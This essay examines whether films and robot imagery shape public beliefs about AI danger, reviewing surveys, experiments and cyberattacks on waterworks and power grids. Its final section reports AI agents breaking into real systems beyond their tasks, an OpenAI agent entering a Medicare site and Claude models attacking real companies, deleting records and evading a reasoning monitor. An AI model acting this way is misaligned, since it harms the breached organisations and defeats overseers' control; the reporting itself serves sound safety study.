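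The villain of the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, from 2023 and 2025, is a program called the Entity. It tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel, imitates a colleague's voice over the radio and employs a human assassin. In the second film it also has a cult of human followers, takes over the world's nuclear weapons one country at a time, and demands access to a secure bunker in South Africa where it can survive the war it is planning. Together, the two films took nearly $1.2 billion.

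Popular films have shown disembodied AI causing or nearly causing physical catastrophes for more than forty years, though this doesn't make the scenarios realistic. The most famous killer-robot film is one of these films. If films teach people that AI needs a robot body to cause such a catastrophe, they probably do it through the images people remember, because the plots contradict that idea.

### Presidents and generals

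At least two American presidents watched one of these films at Camp David and reportedly took it seriously. Fortune (2023) reported that the first of the *Mission: Impossible* pair "helped inspire" Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

The evidence that the film led to Biden's order on AI is thin. It comes from Bruce Reed, a White House aide who watched the film with Biden and told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was joking about a president who was already worried. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings before the order. Biden's Cabinet discussed AI twice, and he saw fake images of himself and heard about software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.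 The film may have added to his concern, but he would very likely have issued the order without it.

Ronald Reagan's case is stronger because the film came first and prompted his inquiry. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that he saw *WarGames* the weekend it came out and a few days later asked a White House meeting, "Could something like this really happen?" The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account the Modern War Institute at West Point summarises, traces NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security, to that question. But Reagan went on to ask whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers, a concern that came from the film's teenage hacker rather than its AI.

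Military officials who refer to *The Terminator* have tended to focus on its robot. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of AI-guided machines that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Both men were worried about armed machines, so they referred to the film's robot and left out the computer network that starts its war. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, gives both examples and argues that such talk can hide more ordinary uses of AI, such as software that processes data and helps to choose targets.

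An official who mentions a film may not have got the worry from it, since a famous robot is also a quick way to explain a worry they already had. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons expert Paul Scharre, who wonders how the debate on autonomous weapons would differ if Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can compare people who have watched different amounts of science fiction, and they can run experiments.

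### What viewers believe

The comparison comes from *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020. When asked to describe AI in one word, 37 per cent chose "robot", "android" or something similar. This is well above the share in any of the surveys that asked for descriptions or first thoughts, perhaps because one word leaves no room for an answer like "software that learns", and perhaps also because ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

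In the same survey, only 16 per cent of people said they tended to think of AI as embodied, while 19 per cent said disembodied and 51 per cent said it depended on the context. If everyone answered both questions, then more than half of the people whose word for AI was "robot" did not say they thought of AI as embodied. Neither question covered what AI would need in order to kill people.

Nader and colleagues found that people who said they got information about AI from films, television or games were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Only 228 people thought it could.

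The paper did report a link between finding on-screen AI realistic and believing that AI could take over the world. Among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 108 out of 455 (24 per cent) held that belief, compared with 33 out of 175 (19 per cent) of those who disagreed. The paper describes the first group as 1.3 times more likely to hold it and gives a p-value of 0.005, which would mean that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But a standard chi-square test on those four counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the gap could easily be chance. The published p-value may come from a different comparison.

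Even a solid correlation would not show which caused which. Someone who already thinks that AI is dangerous has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic, even if they learned nothing from it. The paper's abstract also describes people who chose one survey option as believing in "apocalyptic robots", although the option said only that AI could take over the world. Someone thinking of an AI without a robot body, such as the Entity, could have ticked it.

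People also don't seem to accept everything they see. Thirty-five per cent called the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, compared with 54 per cent for *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice on his computer. The researchers also held focus groups, in which only one participant thought a doomsday like Skynet's was realistic. That person expected an AI to destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product, and said it would be nothing like the films.

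### The killer-robot experiment

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether science fiction affects what Americans think of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They describe it on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

A survey asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards. The survey also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons than a neutral description did.

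Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had similarly found in an earlier survey that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

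The result was different for people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and even more if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, and people who choose to watch dozens of science fiction films may differ from others in many ways. So the study shows that reminding fans of the films can change their answers, but not that the films made them oppose the weapons in the first place.

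The experiment also could not detect any influence that killer-robot films may have built up on everybody else over thirty years. Nearly every American adult has seen the Terminator somewhere, if only on a poster, so the experiment compared people who had just thought about such films with people who had thought about them less recently. Any long-term influence would be present in both groups. The study is evidence against the idea that a scary phrase or a passing reminder is enough to frighten the public.

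In their experiment, Young and Carpenter asked about weapons that are robots, or close to it, and not about AI without a body. Their results therefore can't show whether thinking of the Terminator makes a hacked power grid seem less dangerous.

### What people learn from one film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films from 2012, both set in the near future and about an hour and a half long. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he has built a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The researchers excluded students who already knew one of the films or missed the second part of the study, which left 56.

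Right after the film, the students rated seven statements about how clearly they understood what service robots could do for old people. Those who had watched *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher on a five-point scale. When the students answered again online about sixteen days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. This is a large effect for such a small experiment.

This result is less surprising given what the scale measured. One statement was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just learned about such chores by watching a robot do them for an hour and a half. The film had no overall effect on whether they would want to use a robot like that themselves. Appel and colleagues found signs of an indirect effect, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel closer to them, and those who felt closer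 tended to want one. But the researchers assigned only the film, so these last two links are correlations.

A single film can give people a clearer idea of a humanoid robot, and the effect can last at least two weeks. This is the best experimental support for the first part of the critics' account, that people get their image of robots from the screen. It doesn't show that people apply that image to AI in general. *Robot & Frank* was also unlikely to teach viewers that AI needs a body to kill, because its robot is friendly. Appel and colleagues say a film about dangerous technology might have had a different effect.

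Fiction can change people's political attitudes as well as their idea of a machine. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which stories about dystopias, such as brutal future dictatorships, made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce their trust in politics, though many had assumed they would. Fiction seems to change some beliefs and not others, and it is hard to predict which. A story's setting may also matter. Appel and colleagues cite work by Rapp and others, who found that people use facts from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than facts from an ordinary one.

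### The picture beside the article

Critics of stock images claim that news pictures lead people to imagine AI as a robot, but none of these studies tested this. A reader looks at a white android above an article about chatbots for a second or two, while a film lasts an hour and a half, and the article may not mention robots. Testing the claim would require researchers to change the picture and keep the article's text the same. Until then, the claim is an inference.

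It is reasonable to infer that pictures of robots lead readers to connect AI with robots, because people learn from images and robots are common in stock libraries. But editors may choose robots because readers already make that connection, which could also come from films, toys or real machines. Robots also made up only a small share of the pictures the German newspapers printed.

Researchers could cheaply test whether pictures change beliefs about AI. They would randomly assign people to three groups and show everyone the same article about the risks of AI, with a picture of a humanoid robot for the first group, a picture of a data centre for the second and no picture for the third. They would then ask everyone how AI might cause a very large number of deaths, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list that includes an army of robots, an attack on the power grid and a virus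 made by people whom the AI had deceived. Finally, they would ask whether AI could do any of this without a robot body.

The sample would have to be much larger than 56 students, since one small picture probably has a small effect. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who saw no picture thought AI needed a body, and that the robot raised this to 35 per cent. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed in each group would be about

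7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370 people,

or roughly 4,100 for all three. Pew's survey in February 2026 was larger than that. If the robot raised the figure by ten points instead of five, about 350 people in each group would be enough.

Researchers could also use the answers to test the critics' claims separately. If the robot picture made more people mention robots in their own words but did not change how many thought a body necessary, it would have affected only what came to mind. If it made fewer people think the attack on the power grid possible, it would have caused discounting. If the groups did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, as in the killer-robot experiment, because the people shown no picture have also been seeing images of robots for years. Researchers could partly get round this by giving people a news feed for a month, with pictures of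 robots in one version and data centres in the other, and questioning them again some weeks after it ended.

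## Whether picturing robots makes people discount other dangers

There is little direct evidence that picturing robots makes people take other dangers from AI less seriously. Researchers would have to show that people discount dangers that don't involve robots, and that picturing robots is the reason. The best-known evidence, a British study carried out in 2016, bears only on the first point, and less clearly than press coverage suggested.

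### Cars, carers and share-trading programs

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to study what the public thought of machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) found that people tended to see uses that "involved embodiment" as riskier than "virtual" ones such as tailored adverts, because they worried about physical harm. They saw self-driving cars as the riskiest use.

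This finding comes from workshops in which members of the public discussed uses of machine learning and charted each one by its risk to society and its value. The researchers then summarized where participants had typically placed each use. Participants did not give numerical scores, and Ipsos MORI warns that such findings are illustrative, not statistically reliable.

Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* nevertheless presented the result as a survey of what frightens the British. It reported that they feared AI in household devices and self-driving cars more than predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. Nextgov quoted Alison Powell of the London School of Economics, who said that companies so often present new technologies as "personal" that people find it harder to see risks to society. Powell's suggestion resembles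 the claim that picturing robots makes people discount other dangers, but she did not report a test of it.

The workshop participants had a good reason for their ranking, since a faulty car can kill a pedestrian while a badly chosen advert is only annoying. Most of the software they discussed, such as programs that tailored lessons or wrote poems, was about as harmless as the advert. Nobody asked them about software that could poison a reservoir, which might have worried them just as much as a faulty car.

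Participants thought medical diagnosis low in risk, even though it was the one virtual use in which they could see that mistakes might be deadly. Ipsos MORI had told them about a Stanford University program that analysed images of breast cancer better than people did, and they expected experienced doctors to check the results. They trusted the software because they had heard that it worked, not because it had no body, so their view of the risk isn't clear evidence of discounting.

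Many participants at first took "machine learning" to mean robots that could learn. The workshops would support the critics of robot pictures if those were the participants who later dismissed the risks of software. But Ipsos MORI designed the workshops to explore opinions, not to compare those participants with the rest.

Ipsos MORI also ran a survey, interviewing 978 people in their homes about whether the benefits or the risks were bigger for each of eight uses of machine learning.

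| Use | Risks bigger | Benefits bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Robots for the armed forces that make their own decisions | 48% | 22% |
| Driverless vehicles | 45% | 27% |
| Programs that invest in the stock market | 41% | 18% |
| Programs that help diagnose patients from medical records | 30% | 40% |
| Robots in the home, for example to care for older people | 28% | 38% |
| Adverts based on web browsing | 28% | 24% |
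| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 15% | 61% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 13% | 54% |

On average, 40 per cent of people thought the risks outweighed the benefits for the three uses with a physical machine, compared with 25 per cent for the five that were only software. But having a body doesn't explain the ranking very well. Share-trading programs worried more people than home robots did, and fewer people saw a net benefit in them than even in armed robots. Home robots tied with adverts. Because people were weighing risks against benefits, a use could also score badly because they saw no point in it.

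People's comfort with a machine can depend greatly on its job, even if its body stays the same. Ipsos MORI also set up an online discussion group of 244 people. Nearly four times as many members were uncomfortable with a machine looking after children as with one looking after older people. One member explained that children are more likely than older people to get their heads stuck in railings.

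A body can make a machine seem less threatening. In *Does the Goal Matter?* (2021), an experiment on how people respond to artificial faces, participants rated a character on a screen as more threatening than a robot they saw on video. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) reviewed 65 studies that compared physical robots with virtual or bodiless agents, and 57 of those studies measured how people perceived them. For every type of task, most results favoured the physical robot. These were sociable robots in laboratories, so the results are weak evidence of how people would judge an armed one.

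A robot's shape can also affect how much people fear it. *Robots in the City* (2026) reports how safe 25 people said they would feel in streets with robots. Some were more afraid of a humanoid than of a delivery robot because they thought it might malfunction and hurt them. One had seen a YouTube video of a humanoid thrashing about after a fall. The study is too small to show how common this fear is, but the video is an example of how people now get their picture of humanoids from real machines as well as from films.

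### Reasons people give for not worrying

If many people dismissed the danger because AI has no body, some of them should say so when asked why they aren't worried. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction, and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. An answer could contain several reasons. The most common reason, given in 36 per cent of answers, was that other problems mattered more. In 23.4 per cent, respondents said that AI would not cause extinction, in 21.6 per cent that it was not a threat yet, and in 8.8 per cent that people would keep it under control.

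Only two people, or 0.6 per cent, said that AI was not physical. Allowing for chance, probably not much more than 2 per cent of similar people would mention it. So critics who expect to win over the public by explaining that AI needs no body would be answering an objection that hardly anyone raises.

More people may have held the embodiment assumption without writing it down. Rethink Priorities counted only what answers stated, not what they might imply. About 80 people wrote that AI would not cause extinction, often with no explanation, and some of them may have been thinking that a program can't hurt anyone. If half of them were, the assumption would lie behind about 12 per cent of the answers instead of 0.6 per cent. There is no evidence that the true share is anywhere near half, but the example shows how much short written answers could leave out.

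People are also not very good at knowing why they believe things. Rethink Priorities warns that they may make up reasons afterwards or mention only one of several objections. The statement itself compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made it easy to reply that those were worse. The people who disagreed were young, with a median age of 30, and came from a website that pays people to take part in research.

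Nobody sorted the reasons of those who agreed with the statement. Some of them may also have assumed that AI needs a body, but expected companies to build the robots. The 0.6 per cent therefore measures how often people gave AI's lack of a body as a reason for disagreeing, not how many people believe AI needs one.

### Worry about AI without robots

People worry a good deal about AI that has no body. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements describing what AI might do or be within ten years. Each person rated a random 15, so each statement got about 230 ratings. The researchers converted these to a scale from −100 to +100, where higher scores meant more risk.

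Misuse by criminals scored 68 for risk, the highest of the 71 developments, and surveillance of private life scored 67. Self-driving cars scored 36 and self-flying aircraft 37, close to the average of 35. Misuse by criminals was also the second most expected development, just behind self-driving cars, so its high risk score was not due to it seeming new or far away.

This is almost the reverse of the result in the British workshops, where cars came top. The eight years between the studies and the choice of examples may explain some of the difference, because the Germans had many more kinds of alarming software to consider. They did not treat surveillance as a minor risk just because it involves no robot. But surveillance isn't a physical catastrophe, and people can fear software that spies on them while doubting that software could kill them.

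The German ratings of catastrophe itself are hard to interpret. "AI destroys humanity" scored 42 for risk, while AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals scored 58. Presumably few people think the second would be worse. They may have been thinking about likelihood, because on average they expected AI to make decisions about jobs but not to destroy humanity. Yet across all 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant link between how likely people thought something was and how risky they thought it. The question also asked about personal risk, which people may have found easier to imagine from AI making decisions about jobs than from AI destroying humanity.

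Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results for the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, which someone could do with a chatbot and no robot.

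The exact figures depend on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, but that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every survey. YouGov asked about technology in general and found that 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, but only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. So most Americans were concerned about two harms that need no robot, although neither is physical.

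Few Americans name robots first when they think of AI (8 per cent in the Pew survey, including those who named science fiction), yet polls show that most are worried about it. That would be hard to explain if people generally dismissed dangers that didn't involve a robot.

These figures don't rule out a narrower kind of discounting. The 73 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may include people who fear a robot army but worry little about hacked power stations. The 8 per cent of adults who picture robots may also be people who don't worry, since they could all be among the 27 per cent who did not say they were concerned.

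If people worry too little about AI, it may not be because they discount dangers that don't involve a robot body. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

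"Don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can choose only two issues may choose rent and a sick parent's medical bills and still care about AI. But these voters already think AI could kill everyone, so telling them that it doesn't need a body wouldn't change their minds about whether it can. It might make the danger seem closer if they had assumed robots were fifty years away.

### Whether correcting the assumption would help

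Rethink Priorities suggested testing whether people's beliefs change when they hear that AI would not need a physical body to cause harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether people see AI differently after reading about it in human terms. The experiment used the answers of 815 Americans, who filled in a questionnaire before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

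Most of them read about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The questionnaires covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

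The humanlike wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. This slightly weakens the case against robot pictures, because if pages of humanlike description change so little, one picture of a humanoid may not change much either. But the study tested wording rather than pictures, and none of its measures was about bodies. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of reading.

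Another 97 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the change in opinion about society was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing it was 37.

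The result for society is more convincing than the one for safety testing. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the change may have come from the questions. The study also had no group that answered both questionnaires without reading anything. The articles did not clearly change what people thought about losing control of AI, which is closer to catastrophe than either of the topics on which opinions did change.

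The articles on danger may also have led people to write about a chatbot in more human terms, though the evidence was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. If the effect is real, reading about danger might itself make people think of AI as more human, which complicates the critics' claim that a humanlike picture of AI distorts how people see the danger.

The experiment shows that one reading session can change some opinions about AI, but it doesn't show that a particular correction would work, because the frightening articles contained many arguments. To test the correction, researchers could give two groups the same article about the risks of AI, but add a paragraph to one group's copy that explains how software can act through hired people and industrial control systems. They would then ask both groups whether AI needs a body to kill on a large scale and, separately, how worried they are.

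The paragraph might well change the first answer and not the second, because someone who had said that AI has no hands might still have other reasons for not worrying. The correction would have worked even if that person were no more worried than before.

A paragraph correcting the assumption could also make people more afraid of everything without teaching them much. Researchers could check for this by asking how dangerous people think a chatbot would be on a computer with no network connection and no one using it. It would also be worth asking everyone again a month later, because people may forget the paragraph much sooner than they forget films like The Terminator.

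### The same harm, with and without a robot

To measure discounting directly, researchers would have to describe the same harm with and without a robot. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) used a suitable method in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did.

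When Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as sentient, people also thought it more autonomous, although the description had not called it that. Giving an AI a robot body might likewise make people think it cleverer or more independent. Researchers who borrow the method would need to ask about those qualities too, or they might attribute to the body an effect that came from those impressions.

Suppose each person reads one of three versions of a story in which an AI contaminates a city's water and kills 5,000 people. In the first, a robot controlled by the AI walks into the waterworks and operates the equipment. In the second, the AI sends commands to the industrial control system. In the third, it pays a contractor who believes the job is routine maintenance. The city, the number of deaths and the AI's goal are the same in all three.

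Readers would then rate how likely the event is and, separately, how serious it would be. A difference in the likelihood ratings would not prove that anyone was mistaken, because the three routes differ in difficulty. In 2026, for example, a humanoid robot would probably have trouble getting past the front gate. Researchers could compare the public's likelihood ratings with those of engineers who run waterworks. They would not need this comparison for seriousness, because five thousand people die in every version. If readers rated the deaths as less serious when no robot was involved, they would clearly be discounting the danger.

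The questions would have to make sense for every version. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) offers a tested set of questions about how dangerous a robot seems, but they are designed for people near the machine. In one of the paper's experiments, participants watched a four-legged robot walk towards them and drop a screwdriver, then answered questions such as how severely it might have injured them. Someone reading about a hacked waterworks in another city could not sensibly answer that question.

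All this would show whether people discount dangers without robots, but not whether robot pictures are the cause. For that, half the readers would have to see a picture of a humanoid first. The discount is the rating for the robot version minus the rating for the software version, and the effect of the picture is the change in that discount. If the ratings out of 100 were 60 and 40 with the picture, and 55 and 50 without it, the effect would be

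(60 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 15 points.

An effect that large would be easy to find, but a realistic one is probably smaller. If ratings typically varied by about 28 points from person to person, detecting a change of 5 points by the usual standards would take

7.84 × 4 × 28² ÷ 5² ≈ 980 people

in each of four groups, or about 3,900 in all, even without the version about the contractor. That is more people than Pauketat and colleagues had in their four experiments together. A smaller study that found no effect would not settle much, since it could easily have missed one. The picture might also raise the ratings for both versions by the same amount, in which case it would have made people more worried about AI in general without making them discount the software.

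## How software has caused physical effects through networks and infrastructure

In July 2026, attackers interfered with the control systems of more than 30 waterworks in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, the well and the treatment plant stopped, and for a time its 1,700 people had only the water already in the tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). The main suspects are Iranian hackers, not an AI, but the attackers worked entirely over a network, without sending a person or a robot to any of the sites.

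### How a message moves a machine

A modern waterworks uses small computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to read sensors, such as tank level gauges, and switch pumps and valves. Engineers set the rules the controllers follow. A controller might start a pump when the water in a tank falls to two metres and stop it at five. Staff can watch the readings and change the rules over a network, so they don't have to drive to every pumping station.

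An intruder who gets onto that network may be able to change the rules too. If the tank is six metres high and the intruder raises the stopping level to eight, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The force comes from the pump, which runs on the town's own electricity and water, not from the software. A short message can therefore have a large effect. The size of the effect depends on the machine the message controls, from a pump that can flood a cellar to the gates of a big dam that could flood a valley.

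Stopping a machine is usually easier than breaking it, and easier to undo. Many machines have protections that don't depend on the network, such as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, water operators say it might be hard to poison a supply remotely, though one came to think hackers might be able to burst a pipe.

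### Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, the computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, broke centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Thousands of these tall metal cylinders spun there at close to the fastest speed they could bear. The worm got into their controllers and occasionally changed the speed, while the control room screens kept showing normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

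This attack required a lot of human work. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm in, probably on a memory stick. The makers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges of the same type. Most experts believe the makers were the American and Israeli governments, though neither has admitted it. An AI with no human helpers could perhaps have written the worm, but it would have had trouble getting it into the plant and testing it on real centrifuges.

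Stuxnet's damage stayed small partly because its makers wanted it to. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but caused no reported physical damage outside Natanz, because they had written it to act only on equipment arranged like the equipment there. Iran also had spare centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. A less restrained attacker might still be unable to use what they learned about breaking one plant's machines to break those at another plant.

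### The blackout in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within about half an hour. An American government team that later interviewed staff there put the number of affected customers at about 225,000. A customer is usually a household or a business, so more people than that lost power.

The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months before they remotely took over the computers that staff used to run the substations. They then opened circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and couldn't stop it. The hackers chose which breakers to open, but another attack in December 2016, which cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, used malicious software that could send commands to the breakers by itself.

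In 2015 staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. They could do this because opening a breaker does not damage it, and because they had vehicles, people who knew the equipment, and breakers that worked without a computer. The control systems took much longer to repair because the hackers had erased data on many of the companies' computers and disabled devices that linked the control rooms to the substations. Two months later the companies were still working under restrictions.

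If the hackers had destroyed large transformers instead, the crews could not have restored power by switching equipment back on. Manufacturers often build these transformers to order, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive.

### American waterworks in 2026

Manual recovery limited the harm in Minnesota too. Braham's workers took manual control of the pump and had the water flowing again in a couple of hours, NPR reports. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives a slightly different account, in which they isolated the affected system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. ("OT", or operational technology, refers to industrial control systems.) Residents never lost their supply, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. When staff in Plymouth, a city of 80,000, found that attackers had reached controllers at two water towers and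 14 sewage pumping stations, they disconnected the devices and ran the equipment manually.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack. Utilities in at least seven states reported similar attacks, according to an alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers mostly locked staff out of the controllers. Some places lost water pressure and others flooded. Low pressure can be a health risk because untreated ground water may seep into the pipes. Some towns told residents to boil their water. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water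 Systems in at Least Seven States* says officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) saw malicious activity against more than 100 water and wastewater systems that month. This was roughly one in 1,500 of the country's more than 150,000 systems, but the head of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told NPR he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

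The attacks did not take much skill. Many of the controllers were connected directly to the internet with no further protection, and some still had their default passwords. An AI that could do only what these attackers did would be able to stop a small town's pumps, but the same water towers and workers would limit the harm.

A more serious case may have happened in Britain. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites an August report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a power plant, which then shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply. Nobody has said publicly what kind of plant it was or which machines the hackers reached, so the case is hard to assess.

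### What AI added for human attackers

As of mid-August, there was no evidence that anyone had used AI in the water attacks, according to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). About two days later, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of a separate threat in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Hackers were using AI-written programs to probe controllers in factories, power companies, waterworks and chemical plants. The agencies judged that the hackers were exploring and preparing, and had probably not yet tried to cause damage.

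Sabin connects these AI-written programs with the water attacks, but the link is doubtful. The agencies' warning is about Siemens controllers, while the FBI and EPA had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell controllers.

Experts told Sabin that AI has cut the time and knowledge hackers need to break in, though it has not fundamentally changed how they do it. In the past, an attacker might have had to buy the same controller as the target or study its manuals for weeks. Stuxnet's makers seem to have needed a good deal of real equipment to practise on. If AI can replace some of that practice, fewer attacks will need government support.

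### AI agents that broke in by themselves

The hackers in all these cases chose their own targets. In 2026, AI agents also entered real systems that nobody had told them to enter.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a different agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. But the agent had created a small test file on the server, so it could change something on a government computer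 as well as read from it. If an agent could make changes on a controller that runs a pump, it could operate the pump.

The agency that runs Medicare learned about the break-in from OpenAI. The company had found it by August while reviewing billions of old runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency's staff first looked at the email the following afternoon. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Timothy Lee argues that somebody would notice a rogue AI. His argument works well for a secret factory or a stopped pump, which people in Braham noticed the same morning, but less well for an agent that gets into a computer and leaves everything running.

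Anthropic found four cases involving its own Claude models, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, testers told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. They also told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the real internet.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
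|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public code library, where 15 systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
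| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The testers had told these models to attack something, so the Medicare agent is a clearer example of an AI hacking unasked, because research on medical spending doesn't normally involve hacking. Still, nobody had asked the Claude models to attack those particular companies, and Mythos 5 put a lot of effort into doing so. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of its run, with clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation. It kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

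An agent could make this kind of error at a waterworks. Engineers test control systems on realistic copies, so an agent could plausibly mistake a real pumping station for part of an exercise. It could then do real damage without any hostile aim or plan to take over anything.

When Anthropic recreated parts of these incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The company doubts how far simulated results apply to the real world. It also stresses that each case involved a single copy of a model pursuing its task without trying to hide its actions, and that its released products have safeguards that were switched off in the tests. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as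 not real.

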